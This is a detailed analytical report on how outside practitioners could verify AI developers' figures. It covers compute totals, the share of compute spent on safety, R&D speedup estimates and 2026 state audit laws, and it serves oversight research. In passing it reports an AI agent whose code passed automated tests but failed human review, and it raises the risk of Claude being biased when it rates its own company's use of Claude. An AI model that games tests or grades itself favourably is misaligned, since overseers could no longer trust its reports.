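The 35% is the average share of top speed that the chips reached over the year, including idle time.

Electricity use provides a second check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts server power at 1,275 watts per H100 and adds about 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of about 1,450 watts. The 100,000 chips therefore need about 145 megawatts at full load. If they draw 80% of that on average, and cooling and electrical losses add 30%, the site should use about 1.3 terawatt-hours in the year.

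| Input | Value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | Within 1% if the provider confirms it |
| Top speed | 10^15 a second | Within about 1%, but twice as high if the developer counts 8-bit operations |
| Share of top speed reached | 35% | 25–45% |
| Other computing equipment | 14% | 0–35% |
| Average power as a share of full load | 80% | 70–90% |
| Cooling and electrical losses | 30% | 10–70% |

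The ranges for other equipment and for cooling are Epoch AI's, and the rest are illustrative. If the errors are independent, the electricity meter reading gives the number of chips to within roughly 30%. Knowing the site's own cooling and electrical losses would reduce the error to about 20%.

Suppose the meter shows only 0.85 terawatt-hours. That suggests about 64,000 chips, and even a 30% error would raise the estimate only to about 83,000. The developer might explain that a third of the chips were at a second site, in which case the practitioner needs that site's meter readings. Or it might say that many chips arrived in the summer. Delivery records could confirm this, but the reported total would then be too high, because the calculation counts a full year for every chip.

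Electricity readings can't be used to check the 35% share of peak performance, because a chip can draw much of its full power while it waits for data. Electricity use would differ little between a share of 25% and one of 45%, and that range could make the total in FLOP wrong by almost 30% in either direction. The provider could, however, confirm the 876 million chip-hours.

Invoices provide a third check. At $2 per chip-hour, the year's compute would cost about $1.75 billion. Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending used prices from $1.50 to $3, and at those prices a bill of that size would cover between 584 million and 1.17 billion chip-hours. The practitioner needs the contract price to narrow that range.

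### What outsiders can find without access

Epoch AI has made this kind of comparison for real developers. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. From this, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents (a unit that converts other chips by their 8-bit speed), with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion was 1.64 million. The two estimates are 6% apart, but for the end of 2024 the spending-based estimate was about 30% higher.

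An auditor would give this agreement less weight than it seems to deserve, because OpenAI supplied the power figure and the spending figure comes from press reports of the company's own accounts. Confirmation from a cloud provider or a reading from a utility would be more independent.

The evidence on Anthropic conflicts. Its reported cloud spending in 2025, $6.8 billion, was about 42% of OpenAI's, but its estimated power capacity at the end of the year was about 75% of OpenAI's. The power estimate comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added capacity late in the year, rented cheaper or less efficient chips, or accounted for its costs differently. An outside researcher can stop at these reasonable guesses, but an auditor would have to find out which was true.

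The other outside sources give looser limits.

| Source | What it shows | Why it is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip shipments | How much computing power exists | The shipper seldom says who will use the chips |
| Cloud invoices | What the developer bought | Discounts and free credits hide the price |
| Power contracts and meters | The most chips a site can run | Other tenants may share the site |
| Satellite images | The size of a site and when it opened | They don't show which chips are inside |
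| Capital spending | What the owner of the chips paid | It includes buildings and other customers' chips |

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice the previous quarter's total. Such a figure limits what all of Google's customers together could have received, but no single customer comes near that limit. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so OpenAI could have hidden a large cluster without making the world total look wrong.

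Epoch AI used satellite images, among other evidence, to estimate the size of the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and its range was still 40,000 to 100,000 chips. The practitioner would do better to start with a list of sites and confirm each one, then use shipments and spending to look for omissions too large to be accidental. She also has to follow the developer's rule for what to count, because including or excluding the compute for models that cloud partners run for their own customers can change the total by 10% to 25%.

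### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide their compute

Safety work used about 6% of all Anthropic's AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven research. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations as examples of the work counted as safety. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledged that developers have no standard method for such measurements.

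A practitioner can check the two percentages against each other. If AI-driven research is part of the same total, the safety compute within it can't exceed the total safety compute. AI-driven research therefore used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute that week, or 57% after allowing for rounding. If the scheduler's records showed 70%, at least one of the published percentages would be wrong, or the two would be defined differently.

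OpenAI's split comes from outside the company and divides the compute differently. For 2024, Epoch AI used investor documents seen by journalists, which showed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models) and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion, which brought research and development to $5 billion, almost three quarters of the total. Assuming three years would have brought it to $6 billion. The documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the last quarter. For 2025, Epoch AI puts research and development at about half of OpenAI's compute spending.

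According to Epoch AI, the final training runs of OpenAI's released models took only 9.6% of its research and development compute spending. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. Most of the spending went to other work, such as experiments, so a regulator who counted only the final runs would miss most of the compute.

These estimates depend on the companies' own categories. Epoch AI doesn't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so it combined the two. It had no comparable evidence on safety.

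### Why the split depends on labels

The developer in the earlier example reported 1.2 million of its 20 million chip-hours as safety research. If it relabelled some capability work as safety, its reported safety share would rise, but its chips, electricity bill and cloud invoice would stay the same. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests and training it to write better code can use the same program on different data.

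A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI lists both the amount and the allocation of compute as verifiable now or soon. Outside evidence supports that claim for the amount, and may support it for allocation between companies, or between sites that train models and sites that only serve customers. It doesn't support the claim for allocation between research purposes.

The definition of safety work matters as much as honest labelling. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers log every job and publish how they divided their compute. Its illustrative disclosure puts 64% in capabilities research, 4% in other research, 19% in serving customers, 2% in customer use that feeds back into training, 4% in classifiers that check for misuse, and 7% in idle chips. Those same jobs give at least four different safety shares, depending on what counts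 as safety work.

| What counts as safety | Out of what | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4% |
| Other research | All research | 5.9% |
| Other research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Other research and misuse classifiers | All research and misuse classifiers | 11% |

Dean and Larsen would count work as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which counts work as capabilities work when it advances safety and capabilities equally. Suppose a tool built to find deceptive reasoning in a model is also slightly useful for debugging training runs. Dean and Larsen would classify the work as capabilities, though Anthropic's rule would presumably classify it as safety. They acknowledge that they have no precise definition and that many cases are borderline.

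### Classifying a sample of jobs again

The practitioner can draw jobs at random, with probability proportional to their chip-hours, and classify each one herself from its code, data and project notes. If she makes 59 selections from the 1.2 million chip-hours of reported safety work and agrees with every label, she can be 95% confident that less than 5% of that compute is mislabelled, and therefore that the true safety share is at least 5.7%.

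The practitioner can't set a useful upper limit as easily. Another 59 clean selections from the other 18.8 million chip-hours would still allow up to 940,000 chip-hours of unlabelled safety work, so the true share could be as high as 10.7%. If users mainly worry that developers exaggerate their safety work, a developer could report "at least 5.7%", which she could attest to with far less work than an exact figure would need.

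Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that fall outside capabilities research. Outsiders could then judge the labels, but even if all 30 were labelled correctly, almost 10% of the safety compute could still be mislabelled, and the company would write the descriptions itself. Companies might also resist publication. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A practitioner could read the projects in confidence, though readers would then have to trust her classification.

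The developer's rule also has to state when to classify a job, because a project that starts as safety research may end up speeding up training. In that case, a label based on the project's purpose will differ from one based on its results.

Dean and Larsen argue that, with extra measures, auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. They designed their scheme to verify a slowdown, and in their example capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. If they mean 6% of all compute, an error of that size would be small compared with that fall, but it would equal all the safety compute of a company that uses 6% of its compute for safety.

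### One week in July

Even if one week's compute is labelled perfectly, that week may not represent the year, because large training runs come and go. Suppose safety teams use 1 unit of compute every week and other research uses 9. For 12 weeks of the year, a large training run uses 10 more units a week. The safety share is 10% in an ordinary week, 5% during the run, and 8.1% over the whole year. Whoever picks the week can therefore report either 5% or 10% without misstating anything.

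Anthropic hasn't necessarily done this, and its week may have been typical, but a single week doesn't show how much the share varies. The practitioner could choose several weeks at random after the quarter ends, when the developer can no longer rearrange its work. Reporting the whole quarter would be better. The scheduler already records every job, and classifying a sample of jobs from all 13 weeks would take no more effort than classifying the same number from one.

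### Verifying what a job ran

Researchers are also working on technical ways to prove what computers did without relying on the developer's description. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using devices to tap the network traffic of a developer's servers, then rerunning some of the work in a separate, secured environment and comparing the results. If a developer declares that a job ran a certain model on certain inputs, running it again should give matching outputs. The design uses repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents, could replace the repeated computation if they become practical.

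Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of claims that verification tools might check, such as that certain chips are used only to run finished models, not to train new ones, or that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo is still building the tools and wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most.

A claim that a job was safety research is different because it concerns the code's purpose, not what the code did. The tools could still help a practitioner who classifies jobs. At present she would have to rely on the developer's records of the code and data behind each job, and a dishonest developer could show her a harmless script in place of the one that ran. With a verified record, she would know she was reading the right script and would only have to decide what it was for.

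## Auditing estimates, from Level 3 fair values to AI research speedup

A practitioner can read a job's code and form her own view of what the job was for. She can't check a speedup this way, because it compares the research a developer did with the research it would have done without AI, and no log records the latter.

Auditors meet a milder form of this problem in almost every company's accounts, which include many amounts that nobody can measure directly, such as the share of customers who won't pay, the cost of an undecided lawsuit and the value of an asset that nobody trades. Accountants call these accounting estimates.

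### The fair-value hierarchy

Fair value is the price a company would get for an asset in an orderly sale on the reporting date. American and international accounting rules sort the inputs to that price into three levels. Level 1 inputs are quoted prices for an identical asset, such as a listed share. Level 2 inputs are other observable market data, such as interest rates or the price of a similar bond. Level 3 inputs cannot be observed in a market, such as a company's own cash flow forecasts. An asset takes the lowest level of any input that significantly affects its value, with Level 3 the lowest, so a model built mostly from market data can still produce a Level 3 value.

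Suppose Corbel owns a stake in a private software company. It expects the stake to pay $1.2 million next year and 3% more each year after that, and it discounts future payments at 12% a year for risk and delay. A standard formula gives the value:

value = next year's payment / (discount rate − growth rate)

That is 1.2 / (0.12 − 0.03), or $13.3 million. A discount rate of 11% would give $15 million, and 13% would give $12 million. Corbel's auditor set materiality at $1 million, so a change of one percentage point in a rate that nobody can observe makes a material difference.

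### Three ways to test an estimate

The international standard, ISA 540 (Revised), and the American one, AS 2501, offer the same three approaches, which an auditor can combine.

She can test how the company made the estimate. For Corbel's stake, she asks whether the formula suits a young company, since few grow at a constant rate forever. She compares the $1.2 million with the software company's signed contracts, and the 12% with the returns investors require from similar listed companies. She also compares last year's forecast with the actual result. If Corbel expected $1.1 million for this year and received $600,000, the old forecast may still have been reasonable when Corbel made it, but she will want better support for the new one.

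She can also build her own estimate. Using growth rates she has evidence for, she might decide that any value from $11.5 million to $12.8 million is reasonable. Corbel's $13.3 million is $500,000 above the top of her range, so she records an error of that amount. Under ISA 540, she may include only values the evidence supports, so she can't widen the range to fit Corbel's figure.

The auditor can also wait to see whether the stake is sold before she signs her report. If Corbel sells its stake in the software company for $12.1 million in February, that price is usually better evidence than any model. She still has to check that nothing changed the value between the valuation date and the sale, such as the company winning a large customer in January.

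Estimates also give managers room to raise profit without stating anything that is clearly wrong. Suppose Corbel makes five estimates, each within the auditor's range but $300,000 above its midpoint. She can't call any of them an error, but together they add $1.5 million to profit. The standards require her to consider whether such a pattern indicates bias. A company that chooses the cautious end of each range one year and the optimistic end the next should also make her suspicious.

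Few auditors can value a software company or an oil field themselves, so they bring in specialists. The auditor has to assess the specialist's skill and objectivity and understand the work well enough to challenge it. If Corbel chose and paid the specialist, the auditor has more to check.

Sometimes the narrowest range the evidence supports is $12 million to $15 million, three times as wide as materiality. The auditor may still give a clean opinion under ISA 540, but the accounts' disclosures about the uncertainty then matter much more. International rules require companies to disclose the main Level 3 inputs and, for financial assets, how much the value would change under other reasonable assumptions.

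### How well estimate audits work

In a 2023 survey of audit inspectors by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, 32% of the listed-company audits inspected had at least one finding, and accounting estimates were among the most common subjects of those findings. Inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, though, and a finding means that the auditor did too little work, not necessarily that the value was wrong.

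Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 experienced auditors about complex estimates. Most checked the company's model piece by piece, and seldom built an independent estimate or asked whether the model made sense as a whole. Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012) found estimates in published accounts that could move by many times materiality after small changes in assumptions, and questioned whether auditors could give the usual level of assurance on such estimates.

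Miller Energy, a Tennessee oil company, is an extreme case. In 2009 it bought oil and gas properties in Alaska for less than $5 million, then reported them at $480 million. KPMG, which became its auditor in 2011, gave a clean opinion even though it had a recent market price that was about a hundredth of the reported value. In 2017 KPMG paid more than $6 million to settle the SEC's charges over the audit.

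Evidence from private equity is more reassuring. Jenkinson, Sousa and Stucke (2013) compared the values that 761 funds reported with the cash those funds later paid out. The funds mostly valued their holdings cautiously, except while their managers were raising money for the next fund. Auditors are supposed to look for this kind of bias, but the researchers could detect it only because the funds eventually sold their holdings.

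### What speedup means

Published speedups differ in what they mean by "faster".

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines AI as accelerating human labour by a factor of five if it is as useful for making more powerful AI as having all employees work five times faster. The definition assumes that the company spends as much on computing for AI assistance as on salaries, a condition rarely stated alongside published speedups.

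Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a similar test to the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026. Read straightforwardly, the figure implies that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present position and one in which it had no AI but its technical staff did four hours' work in every hour. That work includes meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely. One low-confidence guess in the online discussion put the multiplier at about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone.

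Even a true fourfold gain in labour wouldn't make research four times faster, because research also needs compute. Economists often use a formula like this one:

progress = labour^0.3 × compute^0.7

These exponents are only illustrative. With compute unchanged, four times the labour gives 4^0.3, or about 1.5 times the progress. Doubling progress would take about ten times the labour.

Acceleration compares this year's pace of progress with an earlier year's, whatever the cause, while speedup compares this year's pace with what it would have been without AI. If a developer doubled its staff and compute, progress might accelerate without any speedup from AI.

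### Trials, polls and counts

Randomized trials come closest to observing how long the same work would have taken without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. It also ran an AI agent on a few of the same tasks, and the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed manual review. A company that counted a task as finished when its code passed the tests would therefore overstate what AI had done.

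METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, a problem that grows as AI becomes more useful. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and these were probably the tasks where AI helps most. METR concluded that the true gain was probably larger and began changing the design.

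Polls are much cheaper to run. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how their output with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR had found that developers overestimate their gains from AI.

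The question covered only the kinds of project that staff would have worked on anyway. This matters because Anthropic also describes AI doing work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Counting that as four years saved assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have paid someone to do the work.

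The 12-fold gain that staff reported in the autumn was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the surveys and interviews consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but they would also be consistent with many other speedups. In the formula above, a 12-fold labour gain multiplies the pace of progress by 2.1. With a labour exponent of 0.2 the multiplier would be 1.6, and with 0.5 it would be 3.5.

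Counting output avoids asking anyone's opinion. He and colleagues (2026) found a 2.09-fold rise in pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A practitioner could verify any of these counts, but they imply very different speedups.

Anthropic reported in a post that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Elsewhere, the post gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer began to climb in 2025, so the two baselines can't both give exactly eight, and a practitioner would ask which is right.

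Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, argued that the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as before. If research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, for example, eight times as much code doubles output. But if half of the new lines were padding, code would really have grown fourfold and output only 1.6-fold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person besides him did.

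### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's 26% figure for AI-led research is based on who did the work, so it doesn't require estimating a counterfactual. It uses the scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which is modelled on the US catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Epoch AI divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one.

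| Level | AI's part in the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | None |
| AL1 | Marginal: occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large parts under close direction |
| AL4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
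| AL5 | Autonomous: does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic applied the scale to internal records, including Slack messages and documents, for its R&D Automation Index, and Claude made most of the ratings.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could have come from Claude taking over people's work or from Claude doing new work. Suppose a team did 1,000 pieces of work in February and Claude led 10 of them. If people went on doing the other 990 as before, but Claude also led 338 new jobs that nobody would otherwise have attempted, its share in August would be 26%, even though it had taken over none of the work people did in February. Most readers probably imagine a handover, which has very different implications for human oversight.

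The share also depends on how the criteria weight each piece of work. If Claude leads 99 small repairs while a researcher spends a month directing it closely on one large project, Claude's share is 99% by number of tasks but might be 20% by hours of staff time. The criteria need to state the unit and should also state whether new kinds of work count toward the total.

Using Claude as the rater creates something like management bias, because the company's own product grades the company's use of that product. In a different study, Anthropic tested for bias in a Claude judge that compared steps researchers had taken with steps Claude models suggested. In 127 cases where the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestion only about 20% of the time. It therefore doesn't simply favour Claude, though some of that 20% could still be bias.

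### The test for a doubled pace

Anthropic has a separate test for whether AI progress has sustained twice its earlier rate, which matters for its safety policy. The test relies mainly on a capability index, adapted from Epoch AI's public index, that combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. According to the web page *Epoch AI*, the adapted version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Most of the index's inputs are therefore like Level 3 inputs in fair-value accounting. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's data, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

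METR's estimate that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 depends on choices of this kind. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested two explanations for the 1.4, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

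The supposed date of the change in trend matters even more. When Anthropic analysed the index around the release of Mythos Preview, later growth was 1.86 times the earlier rate if it placed the break at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it placed the break at the next model, Opus 4.6. Few models came after either break, so one high score could change the slope a great deal.

METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. If progress did run at 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Progress without that contribution would run at 1.18 times the old rate, so AI's added help would multiply the rate by about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18). The speedup over having no AI at all would be larger, because staff already used some AI before October 2025.

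Assessments of the threshold have differed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that Anthropic's document for Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but called it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat), and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

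Before anyone sees the scores, a practitioner would need written criteria that fix the index, the baseline period, the breakpoint and the number of months that counts as "sustained".

### Applying the three audit approaches

The practitioner could check the most by testing the company's method. For the March poll, she could obtain the 130 replies, confirm who was invited and who ignored the question, and recalculate the median. She could recount merged code from the repository. For the automation index, she could measure Claude's rating errors on a sample of records and correct the 26% figure for those errors. She could also give Claude records from 2022, before it could have led any work, and count how many it wrongly places at AL4.

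This approach needs access to the company's working material. For the February 2026 risk report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on material that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An auditor testing an estimate would ask for similar material, plus the raw data.

The auditor can't test the central assumption, which is that people know how productive they would be without AI. A poll measures speedup only if they do, and METR's 2025 trial is direct evidence that they may not. Some of her other tests would fail in a similar way. For example, if Claude increasingly writes the messages and documents that it later rates, the records may no longer show clearly who made the important decisions.

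Independent estimates are harder to obtain. METR's work at Anthropic was not fully independent, because its main calculation used Anthropic's own index, and the two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR also collected data and commented on the analysis. An auditor who builds her own estimate from the company's data must also test those data. Outside data are scarce. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the evidence on AI research automation as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

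METR's range also shows why the usual rule for ranges is a weak check here. An auditor who accepted the range of 1.1 to 2.9 would record no error in Anthropic's published figure of 1.7, but she would have recorded none for 1.2 or 2.8 either. She could try to narrow the range by rejecting analyses she had good reason to think were wrong. If she couldn't, she would have to rely on disclosure, as with a wide Level 3 range, and insist that the company publish the alternatives beside its figure.

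Later events are little help in checking estimates other than forecasts. The poll and the index describe the past, and nothing that happens next year will show how fast Anthropic would have worked without AI in March. thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic gave it forecasts of a future model's metrics. If a developer gave a practitioner such forecasts, along with the speedup they assume, the practitioner could later compare the forecasts with the results. A run of good forecasts would be some evidence for the developer's estimation model, although a forecast can be right for the wrong reasons.

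| Figure | What a practitioner could conclude | What she could not |
|---|---|---|
| Poll median of about 4 | The median follows from the replies, and the company disclosed the question and response rate | Staff produced four times as much |
| Eightfold rise in merged code | The count is right for a stated baseline | Research went faster by any particular amount |
| Result of a randomized trial | The assignment was random and the analysis followed the plan | The result applies to other staff, tasks or models |
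| 26% of research led by Claude | The ratings follow the written scale, within a tested error rate, if raters agree often enough | People handed over a quarter of their work |
| Pace of 1.7 or 1.9 times | The calculation follows a fixed method, and the company disclosed what other choices give | AI caused the change |

Her conclusion on the poll might read: "In our opinion, the reported median was calculated from the replies in accordance with the criteria, and the published description of the survey is complete in all material respects. We express no opinion on whether the replies reflect actual productivity." Some readers would skip the last sentence, so the developer's headline should call the figure "staff estimates" and avoid the word "productivity" on its own.

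### Assets get sold, counterfactuals don't

Auditors sign accounts full of Level 3 values every year, sometimes with ranges several times wider than materiality. Investors find these audited values useful even though they know they are less certain than bank balances. This gives some support to auditing estimates of AI research speedup in the same way, because it shows that uncertainty alone is no reason to refuse.

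Most assets eventually produce cash, so earlier estimates of their value can be compared with the result. Owners sell private companies, and borrowers repay or default. A sale in 2029 can't prove what an asset was worth in 2026, since a lot may have happened in between, and some pension obligations take decades to settle. But across hundreds of assets, the effects of later events tend to average out and a persistent bias shows up, as it did for the private equity funds. Auditors, inspectors and courts can all learn from that record. Estimates of AI research speedup can't be checked this way, because no one will ever observe Anthropic doing its 2026 research without AI.

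Carbon credits are a closer precedent for AI research speedup than Level 3 assets, and a discouraging one. A forest project sells credits for trees that loggers would have felled without it, and an independent verifier approves the number, although nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Probst and colleagues (2024) combined studies of 2,346 projects, from forests to cooking stoves, and estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real cuts in emissions. Many of the verifiers had presumably followed the approved rules, which left room for generous baselines. A practitioner who confirmed that a speedup "complies with the criteria" could likewise lend credibility to a bad estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI.

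Experiments would partly solve this problem. A developer could randomly choose which staff tasks may be done with AI, as METR did, and a practitioner could attest to the result with far more confidence than to any poll. But doing some tasks without AI would slow a company that is racing its competitors. The developer would also have to stop staff from holding back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand, a problem METR encountered in 2026. The comparison group would still use tools and ideas that AI had helped to produce, so the trial would measure what AI adds to a single task inside a company that already uses it widely. The speedup of the whole company would still be an estimate.

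## Who checks AI developers in 2026, and whether they check figures

No law yet requires an outsider to confirm a developer's compute split, its counts of agent decisions or its estimates of speedup. But governments have started to require or encourage other checks on AI developers, some of which could cover these figures. Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028. California has written rules for AI auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. At the federal level, six companies have made a voluntary promise.

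### Illinois: an annual audit of compliance

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year, from 1 January 2028, to audit their compliance with Section 10 of the Act. The rule covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Section 10 requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model.

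The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. This resembles an audit under Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley, but the criteria for good controls in a Section 404 audit usually come from COSO, an outside body, while in Illinois the developer writes the framework it is judged against. Developers therefore have a reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks, because an auditor can test a promise to screen 99% of agents' actions within a minute but can hardly fail a developer that promises to monitor its agents "appropriately".

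Section 10 doesn't mention compute allocation, agent logs or speedup, but the audit can still cover figures on these if the developer has included them in its framework. For example, if the framework's precautions depended on a speedup estimate, the auditor would have to check that the developer ran the test as the framework describes, but not that the estimate was right.

Section 10 of the Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, and this ban may matter more. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section, so she arguably has to check whether the figures a developer publishes on those subjects are materially false. Anthropic's block rate for agent decisions is probably a statement about managing risk. The share of its compute used for safety is a less obvious case. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made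 in good faith, so an auditor could find that the true block rate was double the published one and still report compliance.

Serious incidents mostly fall outside the audit, because it covers only Section 10 of the Act and the duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15. The auditor would examine the developer's procedure for identifying incidents, but the Act doesn't require her to check that the developer's list of incidents is complete. The definition of an incident is also narrow. For example, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

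The Act also relies on a compute figure that no auditor has to check. A developer that estimates that its largest training run used 9 × 10^25 operations does not have to hire an auditor, so nobody independent would check the estimate for errors.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the Act doesn't specify a level of assurance. An accounting firm would have to do a full examination, because American attestation standards don't allow a review (the American form of limited assurance) of whether a company has complied with a law. An evaluator without an accounting licence might interpret the Act's requirement more loosely and sign after much less work.

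The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. However, the developer can make her read this material on its premises and forbid her to copy or keep it. Auditors normally keep working papers so that an inspector can later check whether the evidence supported the opinion. As a compromise, the auditor could keep only a hash of each file while the developer kept the files themselves, so that an inspector could later confirm that they were the ones she had read.

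### California: rules for auditors, no duty to hire one

An earlier version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required independent audits from 2030. A legislative analysis for the California Assembly lists this requirement among the provisions that lawmakers removed to address opponents' concerns. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the final law trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the claims.

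California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 that regulate the people who might check AI developers. Under SB 813, a state agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how to designate independent verification organizations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. In the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. An earlier draft, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, would have created a state commission on AI standards, but the final law does not. Each organization must report to the state every year on its methods, governance and funding, but need not report what it found at any developer.

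Starting in 2029, AB 1405 will prohibit anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It therefore covers controls rather than an opinion on a figure. Auditors' reports must disclose any important gaps in evidence or access. Accounting firms can satisfy many of the law's requirements by following their own attestation standards and ethics code.

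On 18 November Newsom presented an 85-page plan that would go much further, written by a state agency with advice from four outside experts. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Verifiers would need a licence and would give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The plan also tries to ensure that auditors assess risks accurately rather than just for show (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, 2026). None of it is binding until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly after he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's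 AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

One recommendation would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would have to define "automate" before anyone could verify that number. If an agent uses 100 chip-hours of its own processing to design an experiment that then uses 5,000, the developer could report 100 or 5,100. If the developer counted the experiment only when the agent had led the work, the compute figure would depend on the same kind of judgement as Anthropic's 26%.

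If the legislature adopted this duty, an audit of the controls behind the disclosed figures would become a covered AI audit under AB 1405, because a developer would need those controls to comply with state law. Someone would still have to choose to commission the audit, unless the legislature also made verification of the disclosure mandatory.

### A voluntary accord and a European regulator

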